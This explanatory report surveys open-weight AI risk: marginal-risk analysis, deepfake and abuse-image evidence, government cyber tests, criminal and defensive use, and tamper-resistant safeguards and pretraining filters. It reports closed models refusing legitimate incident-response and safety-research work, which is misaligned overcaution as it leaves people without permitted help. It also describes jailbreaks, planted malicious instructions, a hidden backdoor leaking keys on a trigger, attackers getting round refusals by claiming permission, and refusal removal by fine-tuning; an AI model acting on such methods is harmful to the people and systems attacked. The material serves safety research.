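Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, is now building a safety laboratory called Geodesic Research. More recently, he reports, he has begun to run into restrictions on AI research and development in Fable, Anthropic's closed model, while using it for research on safer pretraining. Anthropic has good reason to limit help with building powerful AI, but safety research can look much the same from outside.

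Companies could also give selected researchers deeper access without publishing the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) recommends considering such alternatives when a model is too dangerous to release, at least at first. This would reduce the risk of misuse and still allow some interpretability work. But the company would usually choose the researchers, and it could end their access if it disliked their findings. An independent body could choose them instead, as long as companies had to accept its decisions.

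Pythia is the strongest evidence for openness, since it made new experiments possible and was far too weak to advance the most powerful AI. The argument is weaker for the leading open-weight models of 2026, which trail the best closed ones by only a few months. They are more useful both for studying advanced behaviour and for causing harm, and most come without the data and checkpoints that made Pythia valuable. Publishing only a powerful model's weights creates most of the risk of openness but gives researchers only part of the benefit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) argues that a proper science of managing these risks will need openness about research, methods and tests as well as weights.

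## What happens to a model's safeguards once its weights are public?

The owner of a closed model can block a harmful request, ban the person who sent it and fix the model afterwards. When the weights are public, a user can avoid these controls by running the model on private machines. The extra harm may still be small, because criminals also misuse closed models and can do some of the same damage with older tools.

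### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | What the owner of a closed model does | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests | Come with the download, but users can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Runs separate programs that check requests and answers | Work only where the company or person running the model installs them |
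| Account monitoring | Looks for abuse and bans customers | Hosting companies can do it, but nobody can do it on private machines |
| Updates | Corrects a weakness for all users at once | Users can ignore the new version |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Impossible, because other people have copies |

Only the refusals are part of the weights, and anyone with the weights can remove those refusals by further training at low cost. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the other options. Researchers are trying to build more durable protections into the weights.

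Filters and monitoring partly survive because many people use open models through a hosting company. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could arrange with these hosts to watch for misuse. That would catch careless users, but a determined user can rent chips and run the model without a host. The strongest open models are harder to run privately because they are large, but many image models run on a laptop.

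Organisations with honest purposes have to replace the missing safeguards themselves, as Microsoft and Nvidia warn in joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They also can't assume that a copy from the internet behaves like the original. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models. The altered model handed over a project's passwords and keys when a particular trigger appeared. Microsoft and Nvidia advise users to check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file matches the one the developer published, but not whether the developer's own training was sound.

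### How to measure the added risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, older models and ordinary tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The usual way to argue about it is a six-step framework from Kapoor and colleagues. Some of them worked at Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla and EleutherAI, which all have an interest in open models, but they did not conclude that every release is harmless. They worked through two examples, one of which was sexual deepfakes, meaning sexually explicit images of real people made without their consent:

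1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or of people they know.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older software to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
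3. Establish what defences already exist. Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the result, people with no technical skill can use it. The owner of a closed image model can enforce limits on such use, but users of an open one easily get around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real cases with identifiable victims.
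5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Nobody can recall models that run on a phone or laptop. Websites can still remove variants made for this purpose, and legislators can punish people who make or share the images, though anonymous and encrypted channels make enforcement difficult.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain. Even if future models had strong safeguards, people would continue to misuse the ones already published.

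Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of sexual deepfakes. They judged the marginal risk low for their other example, automated searches for security flaws in software. Attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. A person who appears in a deepfake has no similar way to prevent it.

They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out parts of the analysis. Some described what an open model could do but didn't compare it with a web search. Such a study may be correct about the model, but it doesn't show that releasing the model made anyone less safe.

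The choice of comparison can make a series of releases look safer than it is. Each published model becomes one of the "older models" against which people judge the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the harm by 5%, every one of them looks minor, but together they raise it by

1.05^10 − 1 ≈ 63%

A developer could reduce this problem by also comparing its model with what was available a few years earlier. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of harm and does not weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough by itself to decide whether to release a model.

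### How many deepfakes and abuse images come from open models?

The clearest evidence of harm from open models involves sexual imagery. In 2025 Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a website for sharing image models, for model variants that reproduce a particular person's likeness. They found almost 35,000, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the variants depicted women, some of whom were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

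This count covers tools, so it doesn't measure how many sexual images people made or how many women they harmed. One person may download a variant several times, and another may use it for an innocent portrait. The researchers also couldn't see variants that people shared in private. But the count supports the fourth step of the framework, because so many finished variants are available that nobody needs to know how to train a model. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but the ban did not affect copies already downloaded.

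In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, examined one forum on the dark web. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. The charity's analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under British law. Forum users discussed making such images with open models on their own computers, where no company could monitor them.

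The charity later reported finding 3,440 realistic AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts find only what people post in places they can search, so neither count includes private collections. They also usually can't tell from a picture or video which model made it. The evidence that open models are responsible comes mainly from what offenders write to each other, and it is stronger for the 2023 images than for the later videos.

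### Government tests of open language models

When Kapoor and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2024, they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for security flaws. Language models have since become much better at attacking computer systems. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now regularly test the leading open-weight models.

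#### Resistance to misuse

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, it ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through the company's service. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

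These results don't show that open models are less safe than closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models, also has open weights, so DeepSeek's poor results are probably due more to its training than to its openness. Despite the 8% result, gpt-oss's safeguards offer little protection, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals instead of using a jailbreak.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Security staff also write exploits for legitimate tests, so the task alone doesn't always show whether the user is a criminal. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive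 biology questions than the American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

#### How far behind are they?

To compare models that took different tests, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities to Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point gap multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

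The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested that V4 Pro matched closed models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, estimated the gap at about eight months. Developers' own results are therefore a poor guide to how long dangerous abilities take to reach open models.

AISI looked only at cyber abilities. It gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. In one, called The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI dated each lag by finding an earlier closed model with similar results. The table sets its estimates beside CAISI's:

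| Who tested | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
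| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The evidence for the upper figure is weaker because AISI had only a few simulated networks, and a model may fail on one because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

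AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, and the other available estimates support that caution. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the best closed models in cyber than in general ability, while Epoch AI found that open-weight models as a group were further behind in cyber than in general ability. The lag in cyber therefore can't reliably predict when open models will match closed ones in biology.

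An attacker may also find an open model more useful than its lag behind closed models suggests. In the capability tests, both institutes compare open models with closed models whose main safeguards are switched off, and the public can't buy those versions. If a newer closed model blocks an attacker's requests, the attacker might get further with an open model that is four months older. Open models can also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

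#### Kimi K3

The closed models that AISI matched with GLM-5.2 came before the largest jumps in closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how a stronger open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, compared. UK AISI and CAISI tested it shortly before its weights were due to become public, but they could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted it.

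One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws from the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and asks it to turn each into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The American models could run arbitrary code on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, which Kimi K3 never did. CAISI's earlier assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points means little.

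Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks without help once given initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a route for the attack, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company.

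Closed models have since improved again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not deliberately built in a way to take over the network, but a configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting position than intended. A typical successful run with the newer model cost $168.

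OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI says its measurements can't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. Chinese policy could lengthen the lag. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released recent models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

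### What criminals have done with open language models

Tests like these show what a model can do when an expert sets it up. Security companies have reported what attackers did in practice, but only in the cases the companies found.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, studied four hacking groups that used AI between May and August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, lists health-care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia among the victims. The groups mostly used Anthropic's closed Claude models, but also used DeepSeek's open-weight ones. They got around the safeguards, often by claiming they had permission to test the systems.

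This case supports both sides of the argument about marginal risk. Closed models' safeguards did not stop the groups, so the open models may have added little risk. But Anthropic can ban the accounts and study how the groups misled Claude, while DeepSeek can't do either for a model running on somebody else's machine. CrowdStrike could examine the attacks only because all four groups had left their own servers open to the public, so more careful groups may use a different mix of models.

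In October, a group linked to China targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks, including foreign ministries and American chip and defence companies. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies DeepSeek as one of two models involved. ARTEX, the software that connected the models to hacking tools, can work with many models. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations, and a person directed the work throughout. The developer of ARTEX withdrew its code because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, as copies of a model's weights would if its developer withdrew them.

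DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access to the models. The reports on ARTEX don't establish whether the attackers used downloaded weights or the paid service. If they used the paid service, the company could in principle have detected and blocked them, and the attack would be little evidence of the danger of publishing weights. Counting attacks with DeepSeek as attacks with downloaded models may therefore overstate the harm from openness.

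Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites researchers who found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. This suggests that AI makes attackers more productive, but the groups might have launched some of those attacks anyway, or used another model. The evidence that criminals use open language models is much better than it was in 2024, but it still doesn't show how many attacks happened only because of them.

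### How defenders use open models

Security teams often have to give a model the same material that an attacker would. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) identifies the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

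Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published about a month earlier, and ran it on its own machines. The team used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to SC Media, and Hugging Face says it finished in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen passwords in the records never left the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

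Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in giving this account, but the account is specific and OpenAI's statement supports part of it. CAISI's results also make it plausible. GLM-5.2 did worse in a test of safeguards because it would work on exploits, and a model that did the same would have helped a team that needed to understand an attack.

Developers of closed models can offer defenders another way around the filters. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has given selected organisations access for defensive work to Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release. These organisations get a stronger model than any open one, but they must obtain access before an emergency and may have to send confidential data to a supplier. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

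Open models also help defenders with routine tasks such as finding flaws in their own software. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers because defenders have better access to the systems they protect. That conclusion depends on defenders continuing to have better tools and investing in using them. Because open models lag behind the best closed ones, defenders with access to those closed models have several months to repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model. Many small organisations have neither that access nor the staff to install repairs so quickly.

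## Can safety be built into the weights themselves?

Because users can cheaply remove trained refusals from a downloaded model, researchers have tried two ways to make safeguards harder to remove. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text so that the model never learns it, or train the finished model to resist later changes. Keeping knowledge out has worked better so far, but the best evidence comes from one field, biology, and from fairly small models.

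### Filtering the pretraining text

EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested filters in *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper. Other public studies of filtering had used models with fewer than 2 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew little of the biology behind biological weapons. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, facts about virology and laboratory techniques that are fairly harmless on their own but that someone with dangerous expertise would also know.

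Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program searched the training text for these terms, and about 92% of the documents passed because they contained fewer than two.
2. A small model trained to sort documents read the remaining 8%. It had learned from about 198,000 examples, some of which experts had labelled, and it removed the documents it judged too close to the dangerous subject.

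The keyword search saves computing because most web pages have nothing to do with viruses. The sorting model then keeps harmless documents that happen to contain the search terms. In the text used in the last part of pretraining, the search flagged 9.4% of documents and the sorting model removed 5.0% of all documents, so almost half of the flagged documents were kept.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, using the same design as one of the Pythia models. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document the keyword search flagged, without using the second stage. For a third, they used the same heavily filtered text for most of the training and switched to text from the two-stage filter only at the end. They repeated a little of the filtered text to reach the same total.

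#### What the filter cost

The sorting model used 0.83% as many operations as training one 6.9-billion-weight model. This share should fall as models grow, because the work of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the work of training also depends on the number of weights:

share = *c* × *D* / (6 × *N* × *D*) = *c* / (6 × *N*)

Here *c* is the number of operations the filter needs per token, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. For a model with 32 billion weights, the same filter would add about 0.18%.

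Counting operations understates the chip time that filtering took. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. At the speed Ai2 achieved, pretraining one of these models would take about 15,800 chip-hours, so filtering took almost a fifth as much chip time as one training run. The chips may have been idle for part of that time, because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. At $2 per chip-hour, the filtering still cost less than $6,000, and developers need to filter each dataset only once.

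#### What the models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made two stricter versions. For the first, they kept the 868 questions that at least one of three other language models could not answer from the choices alone. For the second, they took 1,076 questions and scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare the choices.

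On the test without visible choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still got some questions right, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such tests. The researchers found no loss of ability in everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or subjects unrelated to biology. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

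### How much further training did the effect withstand?

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (single adjustments of the weights) on 305 million tokens of text about the restricted subjects. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few dozen to several hundred steps.

One of those earlier safeguards, circuit breaking, changes a finished model so that harmful material scrambles its activations. It worked as well as filtering until the model was trained further. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon restored the suppressed biology knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. Filtering's durability helps honest users, who often fine-tune a model for their own work and could remove a weaker safeguard by accident.

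Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining, and the attempt took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to make and a collection of truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise. As a precaution, they did not publish the documents their filter removed. In their survey of open technical problems, Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the need for such text is a serious obstacle.

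The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the documents to include errors, then mixed the altered versions into the last part of pretraining. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

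#### Answers supplied at run time

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Many AI systems now search the web before answering, so a filtered model connected to a search tool could find some of the information it lacks.

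The researchers point out that a person with such a search tool could read the same pages without a model. That reply is fair when the answer is in one abstract, but weaker when the task is to combine many papers or work out why an experiment failed. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that doesn't know a field does worse at these tasks than one that does.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied abstracts. But none of the defences worked against attacks that combined further training with supplied text.

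The study has other limits. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. The multiple-choice questions test recall, not the ability to help with a real project. O'Brien and colleagues also say that others could probably find stronger ways to restore the knowledge.

### Training a finished model to resist changes

Filtering cannot help a developer that has already pretrained its model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposes a method for finished models called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard. The training program makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes it briefly as an attacker would, and checks how much of the unwanted knowledge has returned. It then adjusts the original model so that the same fine-tuning would restore less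 of that knowledge. The program repeats this 750 times with different simulated attacks.

The method looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × average over attacks of *L*_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*_retain(θ)

Here, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. *L*_resist is high if the attack has worked. *L*_retain is high if the model has become worse at ordinary text or its activations on that text have shifted from their earlier values. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

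The choice of *L*_resist made a large difference. In an earlier approach, researchers tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model to end up maximally unsure about dangerous subjects. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the attacked model gives to word *i*, they minimised

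*L*_resist = Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

which is lowest when every word is equally likely. With this change, the simulated attacks failed along their whole length.

The table gives their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Restricted subject | Score without TAR | Score with TAR | With TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
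|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The knowledge mostly stayed suppressed, whereas with the best competing method for biology, the score rose back to 61.3. But the model's general knowledge score fell by an average of 10.6 points, a loss few developers would accept in a product. TAR was less successful at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model.

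### What independent tests found

Other researchers soon found that claims like these were too strong. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined several published safeguards, warned against relying too much on such methods in their current state, and recommended that researchers limit their claims to precisely defined threats. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in tests run by others, the best methods last only several hundred training steps.

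Part of the problem is that each group chose its own tests. A developer tests against the attacks it had in mind, and a safeguard that stops those may fail against a slightly different one. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common set of tests, to make the results comparable. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. A result counted only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, since a model that complies but has lost its knowledge isn't very dangerous.

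Every model reached at least 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 with published defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had also reduced the model's general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A smaller set of tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights showed no sign that larger models resist tampering better.

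Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models each. None held against the full-strength tests, but some helped against a much weaker one, in which only 2% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and training stopped after 64 steps. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's score in this test from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data it has not checked carefully, but they would not stop someone determined to remove the safeguard.

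TamperBench measures whether models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering, not whether they still lack the knowledge filtered out of their training data, so it neither confirms nor contradicts *Deep Ignorance*. Casper co-wrote both papers and the survey, so a test of the filtered models by people who did not help build them would be useful.

Resistance to fine-tuning also addresses only part of the problem. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that users who run a model themselves may be able to bypass its safeguards without changing the weights.

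#### What is a delay worth?

No safeguard in the weights can hold against unlimited training, because someone with enough text and computing power can teach a model anything. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that tamper resistance therefore only increases the resources an attacker needs, and that attackers still need very few. It adds that an attacker may have a model to help with the engineering. On this view, a safeguard that took an expert a week to remove in 2025 could become easier to remove as AI systems improve.

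Higher costs can still matter, because many people who would misuse a model have little money or skill. But an attacker will choose the cheapest route:

cost of misuse = min(cost of restoring the knowledge, cost of using another model)

If an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download, people can easily use it instead, so filtering one model achieves little. Filtering is most valuable in the strongest open models, or when most leading developers do it. Both conditions are hard to meet when so many developers in different countries publish weights.

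### Where filtering fails

#### Knowledge that is both useful and dangerous

A filter needs a boundary between text to keep and text to remove. Specialised virology is a fairly good candidate for removal because most users never need it, though doctors and vaccine researchers do. Casper and colleagues name hacking as a harder case. A programmer repairing a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and the same articles explain both. GLM-5.2 would have been much less useful to Hugging Face's investigators if its training data had contained nothing about hacking.

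Removing the articles might not work, because a model that learns ordinary programming very well could infer how programs fail. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question for every field, because language models can draw general conclusions from facts scattered across their training text. A developer could keep every document about weapons out of a dataset and still not know what the model will infer from the remaining chemistry and engineering.

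Filtering has not always worked, even for technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which a filter for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and another in which filtering did not durably remove knowledge of narrow scientific topics. They suspect that the details of the filter matter. But developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how much computing power they used, so outsiders can't compare the successes with the failures.

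#### Tendencies

Tendencies such as rudeness, flattery and willingness to help with crime don't depend on a model knowing rare facts. Maini and colleagues filtered harmful text from the training data for their SafeLM models. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that those trained on filtered text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered text. In some earlier tests, models trained on filtered text were easier to trick with harmful prompts than models trained on unfiltered text.

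O'Brien and colleagues suggest a possible explanation: a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of them, while a tendency can arise from text of every kind. A model may also need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. This explanation fits the results so far, but the researchers call it speculation and haven't tested it by filtering the same model for both knowledge and tendencies.

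Adding good examples, such as Tice's documents about well-behaved AI, may work better than removing bad ones, though fine-tuning weakens the effect. Applicants seeking money on Manifund propose to go further by using safety-training methods during pretraining, rather than on a finished model as developers normally do. They hope to find out which methods work and when to start them.

### What the field still lacks

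Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern filtering training data. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering, or how well filters work across many languages and on images and video. Mistakes are expensive because a developer may discover only at the end of pretraining that its filter failed. They also call for defences trained against a wider range of tampering, and for agreed tests that cover more than fine-tuning. TamperBench partly meets the need for such tests, but few researchers have studied how well defences work after someone compresses a model, merges it with another or trains a new model to imitate it.

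A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers while watching for misuse, but researchers don't know how easily users could reconstruct the missing part. It could also encrypt the weights, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of a mid-sized language model. Watermarks in a model's output could help investigators trace an altered model back to its source, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can erase them.

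Casper and colleagues also examined what each of ten leading organisations reported about its most-downloaded model released in 2025. Six wrote at least a sentence or two about removing unsafe training data. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, described testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to cause harm. Developers may do more than they report, but users and regulators can't check work that isn't described.

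The survey attributes this to weak incentives. A company pays for a safeguard and risks making its model slightly worse, while the public gets the benefit. Some developers' terms also discourage outsiders from testing their models' safety. Non-profits and government institutes have therefore done much of the published work, usually on models far smaller than the ones people use.

### The accelerator run by EleutherAI and FAR.AI

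EleutherAI now lists safeguards that survive fine-tuning among its main lines of safety research. It also runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2022. The partners have complementary experience, since EleutherAI helped build the filtered models and FAR.AI researchers helped build TamperBench. EleutherAI describes the accelerator as a programme for the wider community but gives no budget, participant list or results.

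FAR.AI has much more money than EleutherAI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI received more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and a safety fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies. The announcement mentions fellowships, workshops and a new governance team but not the accelerator, so it doesn't show how much the accelerator can spend.

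Such a programme could afford small pretraining experiments. At Ai2's training speed and $2 per chip-hour, another model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $32,000 to train. Testing whether a filter still works in a model the size of the larger Olmo 3 would cost about $1.6 million for the main run alone. The researchers would also have to train an unfiltered model for comparison, unless they could use Olmo 3 itself.

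## How is the decision to release made, and what does the law require?

A developer can't recall published weights or fully protect them from tampering, so it has to judge a model's danger before releasing it. OpenAI made this decision a public issue in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2. In 2025, it tested an open-weight model by trying to make it dangerous. The European Union now requires risk assessments for the largest models, whether open or closed. In the summer of 2026, American companies and officials argued about whether to restrict open models at all.

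### GPT-2's release in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a news story in fluent English for several paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It therefore published the smallest version first and the larger ones over the next nine months:

- February 2019: 124 million weights
- May: 355 million
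- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion

OpenAI used the intervals between releases of GPT-2 to look for misuse. Its staff followed online discussions of the model, and four research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with the company. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news articles that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-weight version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so the last doubling in size made little difference to credibility. An extremism research group at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the text from the largest version, but the company thought the program was too unreliable to use alone.

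When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. But its staff could see only what people discussed publicly, and a government that used the model for propaganda would have had no reason to disclose it.

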